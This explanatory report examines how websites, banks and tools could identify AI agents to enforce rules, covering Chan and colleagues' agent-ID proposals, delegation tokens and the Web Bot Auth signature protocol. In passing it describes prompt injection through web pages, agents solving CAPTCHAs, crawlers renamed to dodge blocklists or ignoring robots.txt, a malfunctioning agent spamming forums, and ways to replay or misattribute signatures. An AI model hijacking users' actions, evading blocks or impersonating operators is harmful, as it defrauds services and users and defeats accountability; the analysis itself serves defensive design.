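# Identifying AI agents at the websites and tools they use as a way to enforce rules

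## The idea of enforcing agent rules at the services agents call

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions for a user, such as searching websites, filling in forms, placing orders and moving money. Almost everything an agent does passes through a computer that belongs to someone else, so rules about agents could be enforced there. If the people who run a website, bank or software tool could tell which agent is calling and who is responsible for it, they could turn the agent away, keep a record of it or help find that person. A rule could then take effect without a regulator first finding everyone who builds agents.

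### Who stands behind an agent

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, treat an agent as a machine-learning model plus the software that gives the model memory and lets it use tools. This software, called scaffolding, often comes from someone other than the model's maker. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, people build many agents by adding scaffolding to existing models.

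A joinery workshop of ten people might use an agent to buy its supplies. A large AI company, the model developer, trained the model. A freelance programmer, the builder, connected the model to ordering software. A hosting company, the operator, runs the agent on its machines and would be the first to hear a complaint about its traffic. The workshop is the user. Its office manager tells the agent that the workshop needs forty hinges by Thursday, for no more than €300. The agent then calls three receiving services. It orders the hinges on a shop's website, pays through the bank's programming interface (which takes instructions from software rather than from a person) and enters the invoice in an online bookkeeping tool.

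The shop sees very little of this. Cloudflare, a content delivery network (a company that relays and filters traffic for many websites), described the difficulty in November 2026 in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). An agent on a remote machine is an intermediary, so the website deals with the agent instead of the person. Rijo (2026) reported in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that the company lists 14 resulting problems, from disputed purchases to articles fetched without anyone seeing the advertisements, and holds that websites bear nearly all the cost. Cloudflare sells tools for managing this traffic, which is a reason for some caution about its account of the damage, but its description of what a website can see is less open to dispute.

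### Why regulators cannot easily reach every builder

A legislature could put duties directly on the builder, but Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) explain in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* why that is hard. They define "downstream developers" as all those who fine-tune or otherwise modify another company's model, including by adding scaffolding, so the freelance programmer is one of them. Such developers range from individuals to multinational corporations, work all over the world and need little capital. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for accessing and adapting OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Coding agents have since lowered the barrier to entry further, as Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*.

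Model developers are far fewer, and Williams and colleagues expect rules on them to be necessary. But a developer cannot foresee every modification to its model, and it has little control after publishing the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) for anyone to download. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI models in use, relays the argument that oversight through the largest cloud providers also leaves these open-weight models ungoverned, because people can run them elsewhere.

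Existing law fits the workshop's agent badly. The European Union's AI Act divides duties among the providers of general-purpose models, the providers of AI systems and the deployers who use them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents spread responsibility and knowledge across so many parties that none has a complete view. If the workshop connects the bookkeeping tool to a second company's invoice-reading system, the analysis in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) implies that nobody is the "provider" of the whole chain. Recent California and New York laws cover only large developers, so they don't apply to the freelance programmer.

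Enforcement capacity is also limited. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 for all its tasks, while METR, a private organisation that tests advanced models mainly for the risks of autonomous action, had 30 for that subject alone. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should look to the tools, permissions and interfaces that agents use.

### The enforcement chain and its assumptions

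According to Chan and colleagues, whatever restricts an agent's interactions also restricts the harm it can do. If a rule requires every agent that spends money to have a legal person behind it, for instance, the services these agents call can check for proof and deny access to agents without it. A programmer who has never heard of the rule will find that shops and banks reject the agent, and must then comply or accept that it can't buy anything. Web browsers offer a modest precedent, since their warnings about sites without an encrypted connection put pressure on site owners without any inspection.

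The first link assumes that lawmakers can define whom the rule covers and that software can carry proof of compliance in a message. Both assumptions are uncertain. The AI Act does not define "agent", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, and GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* found it unclear whether the Act's duty to label certain AI activity extends to the actions of agents. A narrower rule is easier to draft. For example, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require AI-powered "stealth" crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to disclose their identity and purpose, according to MediaPost's *Deceptive AI Web Crawlers Targeted Through Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Identity is also among the easier things to prove in a web request. It is much harder to prove that somebody competent has tested the agent, because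 the shop can only rely on a certificate and therefore has to trust whoever issued it.

The middle link assumes that services are able and willing to check. Many have their own reasons to do so, since more than half the traffic reaching sites on Cloudflare is now automated, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). A bank may lose money on a fraudulent payment, but a shop gains a sale from an anonymous agent, and if it refuses, it loses that sale to a competitor that doesn't. Unless the law also requires services to check, the link depends on their interests happening to match the legislator's.

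Services may also refuse agents too often. Pattison and colleagues argue that platforms already block agents or degrade their access, often in secret, and draw little distinction between a malicious bot and an agent acting with a user's express authority. They would allow a restriction only if it addresses a concrete harm by the least restrictive means. This is a serious objection to letting private companies enforce the rules. A shop that turns away every agent to stop customers from comparing prices is enforcing only its own rule, and outsiders cannot tell its refusals from lawful ones.

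The final link looks the weakest, because a service can't refuse an agent for lacking proof unless it knows the visitor is an agent. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that services may be unable to tell an agent working inside a customer's own browser or app from the customer. The shop could demand proof from everyone, but that would burden its human customers. If it demanded proof only from visitors that declare themselves to be agents, the easiest way for an agent to avoid the rule would be not to declare itself. The bank is better placed because it already makes every customer log in. Enforcement should therefore work better at services that know their customers than on the open web.

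### Refusing, logging and tracing

"Identifying" an agent can mean several things, and the information a service needs depends on what it intends to do.

To decide whether to refuse an agent, the shop may not need a name, only whether the agent belongs to an approved group, such as those whose operators have accepted the shop's terms. Chan and colleagues call linking an agent to a legal person "identity binding". They stress that the link need not be public and can stay hidden from the service or show only that some real person is responsible.

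For logging, a service also needs a stable label that is identical at each visit, though it need not reveal anybody's name. If an agent places and cancels the same order sixty times in an afternoon, the label lets the shop connect the sixty orders and bar that agent the next day without barring every other agent that the same hosting company runs. Cloudflare offers its customers such a label, the Hashed User ID. A hash is a scrambled form of a piece of data. The same input always yields the same hash, but recovering the input from the hash is meant to be impractical. Rijo reports that a site can use this label to act against one abusive account while other users of the same agent carry on. A label would also be useful in the bookkeeping tool, where the workshop may want to see which entries its agent made and which the office manager typed.

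If the agent orders 4,000 hinges and the workshop will not pay, the shop needs someone it can send a bill or a lawyer's letter to. A label alone does not identify a legal person, meaning a human or organisation that can answer in law, and some online accounts lead only to a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary, rather than the shop, could keep the person's name and release it when needed, much as internet providers can share subscriber information in a criminal investigation.

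Cloudflare's *Building a better Internet with responsible AI bot principles* asks companies to disclose the legal entity responsible for an AI bot and a point of contact. In the case of the 4,000 hinges, this would lead the shop to the hosting company, which would then have to identify the customer from its records. The bank can trace the payment to the workshop's account even if it doesn't know that an agent sent the instruction.

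A service does not need to collect legal names just to refuse an agent's request. Collecting them reduces anonymity, which can expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowing, and attackers can use a leaked log to find agents worth attacking.

### The older signals

According to Pattison and colleagues, websites before 2024 managed automated visitors with technical clues and a voluntary convention called robots.txt, a text file in which a site lists the pages it asks crawlers to leave alone. Under the published standard, the RFC Editor's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, crawlers are "requested to honor" these rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". Most scrapers complied, but early AI crawlers such as PerplexityBot disregarded the file. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, only six come with an explicit statement that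 their crawlers respect robots.txt. Rijo (2026) noted in *Google lists six ways sites still block its AI agent* that the file generally does not apply to Google's agent.

The user-agent string is a line of text that a browser or other program sends to identify itself to a website. The sender can write anything there. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web’s Rules of Engagement* mentions reports that AI companies renamed their scrapers when the old names were added to blocklists. The string can also fail to identify an agent without any intent to deceive. *FP-Agent* (2026), a study of how to recognise browsing agents, notes that many of them run on Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser, and so send a generic string that does not set them apart.

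Internet addresses are harder to fake, and some operators publish the ones their agents use. But addresses change, and many customers of a hosting company may share one, so a shop that blocks a badly behaved agent by its address may also block the workshop's agent. Some sites already block Google's agent because of shared addresses, even though their owners have chosen to allow it. A site can also fail to block a program that uses a residential proxy, which routes traffic through a household connection and so gives the program the address of a private home.

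Behavioural detection relies on signs such as inhuman request rates or traces of a browser that runs without a screen. Newer agents can avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave earlier bots away. Human-verification puzzles, or CAPTCHAs, are also unreliable. An agent can use its model's reasoning to solve them, according to *FP-Agent*, while puzzles inside a page still stop Google's agent on sites that meant to admit it. The workshop's hosting company therefore has no dependable way to prove who it is, even though it has nothing to hide.

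### What a signature proves

One remedy is a shared key, in effect a password that both sides know. The charter of the *Web Bot Auth* working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards, lists shared keys among the current methods with significant limits on security, scalability and manageability. Each pair of operator and service needs its own key, and anyone who steals it from either side can pose as the agent.

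A public-key signature removes the need to share a secret. The operator generates two mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one and publishes the other. For each message, its software uses the message and the private key to compute a number called the signature, then sends the message and signature together. The shop uses the public key to check whether the signature is valid for that message. The check fails if anybody has altered a part of the message that the signature covers. The operator can safely publish the public key because nobody has a practical way to produce a valid signature from it alone. Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signing automated web requests, applies this method to agents and crawlers. ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* to sign its requests.

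A valid signature shows the shop only that the signer had the private key. Somebody still has to vouch that the key belongs to the hosting company and not to someone with a similar name. A thief who copies the key will also pass the check.

### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication proves who is calling, but it does not give the caller permission to do a particular thing, which is authorisation. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that the identity layer being built for agents will show a website who has arrived but not whether to allow them access. The IETF group likewise deals only with authentication, and only of agents, not end users.

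A correct signature on the hinge order therefore shows the shop that the order came from the hosting company's agent, but not that the office manager wanted hinges or set a limit of €300. For that, the shop would need evidence of delegation, the user's grant of limited authority to the agent. The shop can also give or withhold its own permission, whatever the user has granted.

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads, and the hijacked agent will still send correctly signed requests. Loosemore therefore proposes that, before any consequential action, a service check the operator's signature, the scope and expiry of the person's permission, and the service's own limits.

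### What to ask of each scheme

An agent's identity may refer to a product, an operator, one running copy of the agent or the user it acts for. A shop may therefore know which company hosts an agent but not which workshop is using it.

Someone also has to vouch for an agent's name, and that certifier may be unreliable. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

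What a service can do also depends on what it learns about the agent's identity. Knowing that an agent belongs to a particular group can be enough to refuse it, but won't help a shop recover the price of 4,000 hinges.

*FP-Agent* describes voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth as ineffective against agents that do not identify themselves, and the IETF charter excludes techniques for telling such agents apart from human visitors. A service can fall back on the older signals or, as Loosemore recommends, limit the action itself. The bank can cap the payment and ask the office manager to confirm it, whether a person or a program requested it.

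## Chan and colleagues' proposals for AI agent identifiers

Identifiers for AI agents entered AI governance largely through three papers by Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and various co-authors. Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed them in *Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024) as one way to find out who uses agents, where, why and how. Chan, Kolt and colleagues worked out the details in *IDs for AI Systems* (June 2024). Both papers predate the schemes that agents and websites use today, such as Web Bot Auth, so they describe what identifiers might do, not how existing ones performed. The third paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (January 2025), placed identifiers among other shared systems that agents may need.

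### What an identifier attaches to

An identifier could refer to something as broad as a model or as narrow as one conversation. The January 2024 paper left this open, but by June Chan and colleagues had settled on attaching an ID to an "instance", which corresponds to one user and one history of interaction, roughly a single chat session. Two instances of the same product can behave very differently, because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them.

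The proposed identifier has two parts, one shared by every instance of a system and one unique to each instance. Because software is easy to copy and restart, the scheme also needs rules for when an instance counts as a new one. When a user reopens a saved session, the instance keeps its old ID, since earlier incidents may still explain how the agent behaves. If the user asks for a second version of an answer and then continues from both versions, each branch gets its own ID and a link to their common ancestor.

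*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends one ID per instance, so that a log can distinguish otherwise identical agents. There may be many of them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, cites Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents. However, *AI Identity* (2026) objects that anyone with a model's weights can run many copies at once, so nobody can enforce this rule unless each ID is tied to particular hardware. This matters most for people who run their own agents, because a hosting company can at least track the instances on its own machines.

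### What an ID contains and who may read it

An identifier is a string of characters linked to information about the agent, which Chan and colleagues call an "agent card". Part of the card describes the underlying system, including its test results and past incidents. Another part lists the particular instance's goal, tools and permissions, and whether a person or another agent created it. The card can also name the user, the developers and the company that supplies the computing power. The card for the workshop's agent might show that it is allowed to place orders but not to change the company's bank details.

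*IDs for AI Systems* has a much shorter starting list: a system card (the developer's published description of the system), a database of incidents involving that system, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that the instance created. This list seems more practical, since an operator could compile most of it without asking users for anything new.

The operator (the "deployer" in the papers) would issue the ID and attach it to the agent's requests. People who run an agent on their own computer would need another issuer. Chan and colleagues model this issuer on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues free security certificates to websites.

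Different readers could see different parts of an ID. The hinge shop might see the operator's name, while only a public authority could learn the user's. A bank that carries out an agent's payment should also pass the ID to whoever receives the money. But Chan and colleagues concede that it is hard to stop recipients of personal information from passing it on.

A service also has to know that the ID is genuine. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can show that the ID came from its stated issuer and that nobody altered it on the way. Stopping an attacker from attaching somebody else's genuine ID to a different agent is harder, and Chan and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that tie a record of origin to a particular image or text. They set aside whether the issuer deserves trust. Even an honest issuer can let its information go out of date. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had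 released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original system card.

### Tracing a scam call

In one example from *IDs for AI Systems*, a fraudster starts an agent and tells it to make scam calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly with different operators. Each sub-agent has an ID that names its operator and links to the original agent's ID. When a sub-agent requests a line from a telephone company, it includes its ID, which the company stores in its record of each call.

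Some victims complain to the telephone company, which reports the calls to the police. The police find the IDs in the call records and contact the operators named there, with a warrant if they need the operators' logs. They then follow the links from the sub-agents back to the original agent and the person who started it.

Chan and colleagues claim only a modest benefit. The police could already ask internet providers to trace the sub-agents' internet addresses, if the telephone company had kept them, so IDs might only save time. A fraudster could also avoid the link between parent and sub-agent by copying the instructions by hand into a new session, and one who runs the agents privately need not issue IDs at all. Chan and colleagues respond that the telephone company could refuse a line to any agent without an ID.

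IDs look more useful when nobody is trying to avoid being identified. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums while its user isn't watching. Several forums report the same ID to the operator, which can then investigate that one agent and shut it down.

### What an access token leaves out

Many services already issue access tokens, which are strings that a program presents to use a particular account. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues explain that these cannot replace agent IDs because each token is specific to one service. If the workshop's agent enters false invoices in the bookkeeping tool and then pays them through the bank, the two companies hold different tokens, and neither token shows that the same agent used both services. If the agent presented the same ID everywhere, the companies could match their records.

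Tokens also don't link sub-agents to the agent that created them. Suppose the purchasing agent creates three sub-agents to do part of its work. The bookkeeping tool may be able to identify the account they used, but the token won't show which agent created them. The tool can cancel the token, but the agent can still move to another service that has no record of the problem.

### Why services might ask for identifiers

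An operator has little reason to add IDs if nobody asks for them. Chan and colleagues expect the demand to come from the services that agents call, which they describe as "distributed enforcement mechanisms". A bank, for example, could restrict access for agents that lack an identifier from a trusted operator. Services have their own reasons to do this because IDs could help them reduce abuse and investigate incidents. Governments could also require banks to collect IDs for large transactions made by agents.

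*IDs for AI Systems* adds an incentive for agents to carry IDs. A service could let only agents with IDs skip CAPTCHAs and use an interface that is more reliable for software than clicking through web pages. These benefits mattered more in 2024, when agents struggled with pages designed for people. The 2025 paper already warned that agents might soon manage such pages, and some browsing agents can now solve CAPTCHAs themselves. As the special interface becomes less useful, the incentive to carry an ID depends more on the service's ability to recognise and restrict agents without one.

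Requiring IDs from agents is difficult for a service that also receives other traffic. A service that deals only with agents can demand an ID from every caller. But the bookkeeping tool also receives requests from ordinary programs that have no IDs, such as a script that has copied invoices every night for ten years. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone could extend the system to all software. A website with human customers also has to tell agents from people. A separate channel for agents would make it easier to require IDs there, but agents would still have to choose to use it.

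### The risks of being recognisable

An ID that links an agent's visits to different services can also help attackers. Someone who knows which websites an agent often uses can plant hidden instructions on one of them to try to make the agent transfer money. Advertisers could follow an ID from site to site, as they follow people with cookies, and try to influence what the agent buys. A thief might also use a stolen ID to commit fraud in the user's name. Chan and colleagues worry that an innocent user may lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed, so they advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

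Agent identifiers could also harm competition. If important services admit only agents from certified operators, users may have to accept those operators' terms, including excessive logging, and may be left with an agent that works badly in their language.

For these reasons, *IDs for AI Systems* recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. Services would limit how many requests an agent without an ID could make, but would not block it. This is much milder than refusing access, which a binding rule would depend on. A request limit might slow down a spammer, but it would do little about a single fraudulent payment.

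### Adding the user's permission

An agent needs separate proof that its user has given it permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), which Chan co-wrote, proposes a way to provide this. The workshop's office manager first logs in with an identity provider such as Google and registers the agent there. The agent then carries three digital records. The first identifies the manager, as an ordinary login does, and the second describes the agent. The manager signs the third, a "delegation token", which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

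The shop could check these records before accepting the order and learn that the caller is an AI agent, that a particular person sent it, and that the order is within the €300 limit. Agents now often impersonate their users instead, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025).

The limit has to be precise enough for a computer to apply. South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous for this, so they suggest that an AI model translate them into formal rules for the user to approve. The user may miss a mistake in the translation. The service also has to apply the rules it receives, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the same division of labour.

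Identifiers could also reduce privacy, because the identity provider could track the agent from one service to the next. Chan and colleagues discuss an alternative in which users hold signed credentials and show only the facts that a service needs. This would reduce tracking, but it would make functions such as cancelling a credential harder to build at scale.

### Identifiers without a central provider

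Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose identifying agents without a central identity provider. The agent generates its own pair of cryptographic keys and derives a "decentralised identifier" from the public one. A blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, stores the identifier. The proposal links the identifier to a hash of the model's weights, a record of the agent's behaviour, and a signed statement of who owns the agent and what it may do.

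Their example is a trading bot called AgentX, whose owner, Alice, allows it to make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. The bot normally responds in about 200 milliseconds. When its response time rises to 280 milliseconds, outside the tolerance of 45 milliseconds, the system warns Alice that someone may have replaced the model. She withdraws her permission while a $50,000 trade is pending. Large trades wait about 13 minutes, so the withdrawal takes effect in time to stop it.

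Response time is weak evidence of a changed model. The scheme relies on signs like this because a service cannot inspect the weights while the agent is running, and the stored hash shows only which model the owner registered. A slow network could set off a false alarm, and a careful attacker could keep the replacement model's response time within the tolerance. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also leave special security hardware out of their design, so an owner can still copy both the agent and its private key to create two agents with one identity.

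The ownership record shows that whoever controls Alice's key accepted responsibility for AgentX, but "Alice" may be a pseudonym. Even if the police find her, the system can't make her pay more for any damage than she locked up in advance.

### What an investigator could recover

The proposals would leave different evidence behind after an incident.

| What the service recorded | What an investigator could learn | What might still be missing |
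|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access token | Which account the agent used at that service | The agent's activity elsewhere and its links to sub-agents |
| Agent ID | The operator, the instance, its visits to other services that kept the ID, and its parent agent if the ID includes that link | The user's name, unless the operator discloses it, and what the user allowed |
| Delegation token | The user's account with the identity provider, the agent, and the permission that the user signed | A legal name, if the account rests only on an email address |
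| Decentralised identifier | The registered model, the owner's identifier, and the dates and scope of the permission | The person behind a pseudonym, and proof of which model was running |

In the scam-call case, the delegation token would be the most direct evidence because the fraudster would have signed it, though presumably with a throwaway email account. The agent ID is better for finding the other sub-agents, so police might want both.

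Longer chains of agents are harder to reconstruct. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of how to report security incidents involving agents, calls tracing a cause through delegated tokens an open research problem. It also notes a conflict between reporting effectively and protecting confidential information.

None of the papers reports a test or deployment of its proposal. The three Chan papers set out designs and research questions, and *IDs for AI Systems* calls for experiments. South and colleagues offer a technical framework and a legal analysis. Ramil and colleagues prove that their system would resist certain attacks under stated assumptions, and they list existing software that could be used to build it, but the figures for AgentX are invented. The claim that IDs would save the police time is still supported only by argument.

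## Web Bot Auth and how a signed agent request works

Web Bot Auth is less ambitious than the identifiers Chan and colleagues proposed, but companies already use it. An operator signs the requests its agents send to websites and publishes the key for checking the signatures at a web address it controls. A website can then link a signed request to that address. The signature doesn't show which copy of the agent sent the request, who the user is or what the user allowed.

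### From a company's proposal to a working group

*Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) traces the protocol to a proposal Cloudflare published on 15 May 2025. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare submitted a first draft to the IETF that month, and Sandor Major of Google later joined as co-author. They built on HTTP Message Signatures, a February 2024 standard for signing any message in HTTP, the protocol browsers and websites use to communicate.

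The IETF held an exploratory session in July 2025. *webbotauth* (2025) summarizes what Cloudflare, the BBC, Google, OpenAI and others asked for there, from content licensing to rules for crawlers. On 23 October, the IETF chartered a working group, which met in Montreal on 4 November.

Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell pushed back on the drafts and asked the group to define the problem and the use cases first, according to meeting minutes (IETF, 2025). Campbell also suggested mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity while setting up an encrypted connection, as a less demanding method. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) instead keeps the signature inside the request. This helps websites behind a content delivery network, because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the network, but the network can pass the signed request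 on to the website intact.

The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* charter gave the working group until April 2026 to send two specifications to the steering group that approves IETF standards. One would cover authentication and the other conveying more information about a bot. Guidance on running the system was due in August. The working group missed both deadlines. It adopted its first document, Meunier and Major's protocol, on 1 September, four months after the finished specification was due.

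Adoption means the group has taken on the draft as its own work. Its members still have to agree on the text, and it is unclear how far they got at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, calls agent identity a recurring theme of that meeting but focuses on other groups' sessions.

A law requiring Web Bot Auth would therefore have had to refer to a draft that was still changing. In March 2026, Meunier and Major intended to publish the draft, then called *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026), for information only. By August they were aiming for a full standard and had added a section on what a website may conclude from a signature.

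Cloudflare began accepting signatures in its verified bots programme in July 2025, before the working group existed. The overdue guidance is also supposed to address the protocol's effect on the openness of the web, which worries some people outside the group. *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026), an article for the digital rights organisation Electronic Frontier Foundation, defends automated access to public information as a central value of an open internet. If many websites started to require signatures, a volunteer archive without the staff to manage keys might lose access it has today.

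### What websites want from a signature

A month after the Montreal meeting, Mark Nottingham, who has edited several of the web's core standards, submitted a draft setting out use cases (first version dated 6 December 2025). Meunier and Major worked out what a website needs for each use case.

In six of the eight cases, the website only has to recognise a bot it has seen before. It may want to limit how many requests the bot makes, decide which pages it may visit or show it different content. It may also want to group its log entries by bot, compare a bot's behaviour with its past behaviour, or keep recognising a bot whose IP address has changed. A stable web address for the bot's keys is enough for all of these, even if the website doesn't know who owns that address.

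The other two require a domain name that someone takes responsibility for. A website that names a crawler in its robots.txt file needs to match that name to the visitor. Any additional information a bot sends about itself is only as reliable as the party that vouches for it.

These uses are mostly about refusing and logging requests. None of the eight, at least as Meunier and Major summarise them, is about finding a person or company to hold responsible for damage. A regulator who wants to trace agents is therefore asking for something that wasn't among the websites' main demands.

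### One signed request

Castle, a company that sells bot detection, published a real example. Its staff told OpenAI's ChatGPT agent to visit a test page, and on 1 August 2025 their server received a signed request. It was a POST request, the type that a browser uses to submit data such as a completed form. (To read a page, a browser sends a GET request.)

Three headers, which are lines of information sent with a web request, carry the signature. Signature-Agent contains the address where the site can find the sender's keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers and the conditions under which it is valid. The Signature header contains the signature itself.

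| Part | In the ChatGPT agent's request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The address of the ChatGPT website | Shows where to look for the public key |
| Signed components | The receiving site's name, the method (POST), the path of the page and the Signature-Agent header | Fixes these parts, so that a change to any of them makes the check fail |
| Created | 13:01:38 UTC | Starts the period of validity |
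| Expires | 14:01:38 UTC, which is 3,600 seconds later | Ends it |
| Key thumbprint | 43 characters, beginning "otMqcjr1" | Selects the right key from those published |
| Nonce | A random value | Lets the site notice if somebody sends the same signature twice |
| Tag | "web-bot-auth" | Separates this signature from those made for other purposes |
| Signature | 64 bytes of data | Can come only from the holder of the private key |

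To produce the signature, the agent's software lists the signed components and their values, one per line, and adds the conditions at the end. It signs this text with the private key. It doesn't send the text, because the receiving site can reconstruct it from the request.

The thumbprint is a hash of the public key. Anyone who has the key can compute its thumbprint, so the site can check for itself that a key is labeled correctly.

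A site that receives such a request first reads the three headers and confirms that the signature has not expired. It then looks for a stored key that belongs to the ChatGPT address and has this thumbprint. If it finds none, it downloads OpenAI's key directory, a small file at a fixed location on the ChatGPT website. In Castle's example, the directory contained a single key, valid from 1 January to 8 August 2025. The site compares the thumbprints, reconstructs the signed text and uses the public key to check the signature. It can keep a copy of the directory for later requests. A content delivery network can do all this for the websites it serves, and according to Rijo, most of the checking happens this way.

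The download is itself a risk because the sender chooses the address. An attacker could direct the site to an enormous file or to a machine inside the site's network. Meunier and Major recommend limiting the download's size and duration and blocking private network addresses.

Meunier and Major describe three possible results of a signature check. The signature can be verified, invalid, or "unverified", which means the site could not check it, perhaps because the operator's directory was offline. They advise sites to treat an unverified signature as one clue among others.

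The details of Web Bot Auth have changed quickly. The ChatGPT request gives the Signature-Agent address as plain text, but the August 2026 draft requires a labelled list that can hold several addresses. Sites may still accept the old form.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the sender holds a key published at the stated address. Meunier and Major state that a website can't conclude from this who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anybody authorised the request.

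Castle could attribute its request to OpenAI because it already knew that OpenAI runs the ChatGPT website. The hinge shop does not know the small hosting company that runs the workshop's agent. It sees a valid signature from an unfamiliar address, which might belong to an honest business or to a fraudster who registered it that morning. The shop can recognise the address next time, but it has to find out from another source who owns it.

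The shop also can't learn that the workshop is the customer. Meunier and Major forbid operators from tying a signing key to a particular person, so that websites can't use keys to track people. The key should stand for a company, a role or a product. In September 2026, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service that other businesses use to run agents, signed its browser traffic with its own key, and keys for individual customers were only planned. Blocking a key that many customers share blocks all of their agents, just as blocking a shared internet address blocks everyone who uses it.

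A website can also attribute a request to the wrong company if it looks up stored keys by thumbprint alone. Suppose a fraudster publishes a key at an obscure address and sends the shop a correctly signed request, and the shop stores the key. The fraudster then signs a second request with the same key but names the ChatGPT website as the source. The shop's software finds the stored key, accepts the signature and records the request as OpenAI's. OpenAI would have no way to notice or stop this, because the shop never checks OpenAI's directory. The August draft therefore requires websites to store each key together with the address where it was published.

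Jonathan Hoyland had warned the Montreal meeting of a related weakness, that anyone can publish another party's public key at their own address. Meunier and Major now recommend that a directory's server sign its response with every key it lists, which someone who has only copied a public key cannot do. Operators may omit these signatures, and a website that only wants to recognise a returning address may skip checking them.

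### Blocking an operator that can change its address

A website can block a signed agent's address much as it blocks an internet address today. But the operator can switch to a new domain name for a few euros, and signatures from it will pass the check just as the old ones did. The protocol is not designed to prevent this. Meunier and Major built it for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

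The draft does close one easy route to new identities. Web addresses can end in a question mark followed by extra text, and a website must ignore that text when it compares two addresses. Otherwise an operator could appear as a new agent by changing a few characters. But the draft still lets operators publish keys at ordinary pages of a site, and each page counts as a separate identity. To block a company that did this, a service would have to block its whole domain, and the company could buy another.

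Blocking should work better against an operator that would lose something by changing its address. OpenAI couldn't easily abandon the ChatGPT address, because websites that admit its agent know it by that address. A service could give every operator a similar reason to keep its address by admitting only those on an approved list. A fraudster would then gain nothing by switching to a new address. Whoever maintains the list would have to make the difficult decision about which operators to approve, and the IETF draft has no rules for how an operator gets onto such a list.

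### Stolen keys

The draft has no revocation mechanism, so an operator whose private key is stolen can only delete the key from its directory and wait for each website to download the new version. In Meunier and Major's sample directory, websites may keep their copy for 86,400 seconds, so a thief could keep posing as the operator for up to a day after the deletion.

A directory outage could make the delay longer. Websites must not discard a stored key just because they can't reach the directory, since a technical fault at one operator would then lock its agents out everywhere. But an attacker who kept the directory offline could presumably keep using a stolen key for longer.

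Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy. Short lifetimes help against someone who has copied a signature, but do little against someone who has the private key and can produce new signatures at any time. In their March version, they advised operators to notify the affected websites if possible, but in the August version they acknowledge that the protocol gives operators no channel for doing so.

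No authority can cancel a Web Bot Auth key the way a licensing authority can strike a company off a register. Only whoever controls the address where the key is published can remove it. A regulator that wanted to stop a dangerous agent would have to order its operator to delete the key, or persuade services one by one to block the address. Neither would stop the agent from sending unsigned requests.

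### Copied signatures

An attacker without the key can still do damage by copying someone else's signature. The draft lets an operator sign as little as the name of the receiving site. Until such a signature expires, anyone who sees it can attach it to a different request to the same site, so a signature the agent made to read a price list would also pass the check on an order or a cancellation. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, which would leave a long time for this kind of misuse.

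The ChatGPT request is better protected because its signature also covers the method and the path. A copied signature would work only for submitting data to that one page, and for an hour at most. The signature doesn't cover the submitted data. Castle overstates the protection when it describes the signatures as tied to the content of a request. Its own sample code for checking the signature uses an empty placeholder for the submitted data, and what the placeholder contains doesn't affect the result.

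The missing protection could matter a lot for purchases. Suppose the workshop's agent orders 40 hinges with a request signed the same way. A dishonest employee at a company that relays the shop's traffic could copy the headers and, within the hour, submit an order for 4,000. The shop could also change the quantity in its records, and the hosting company couldn't use the signature to prove the change. In a dispute, the signature would be evidence that somebody with the hosting company's key signed a submission to the order page, but not of what the agent ordered.

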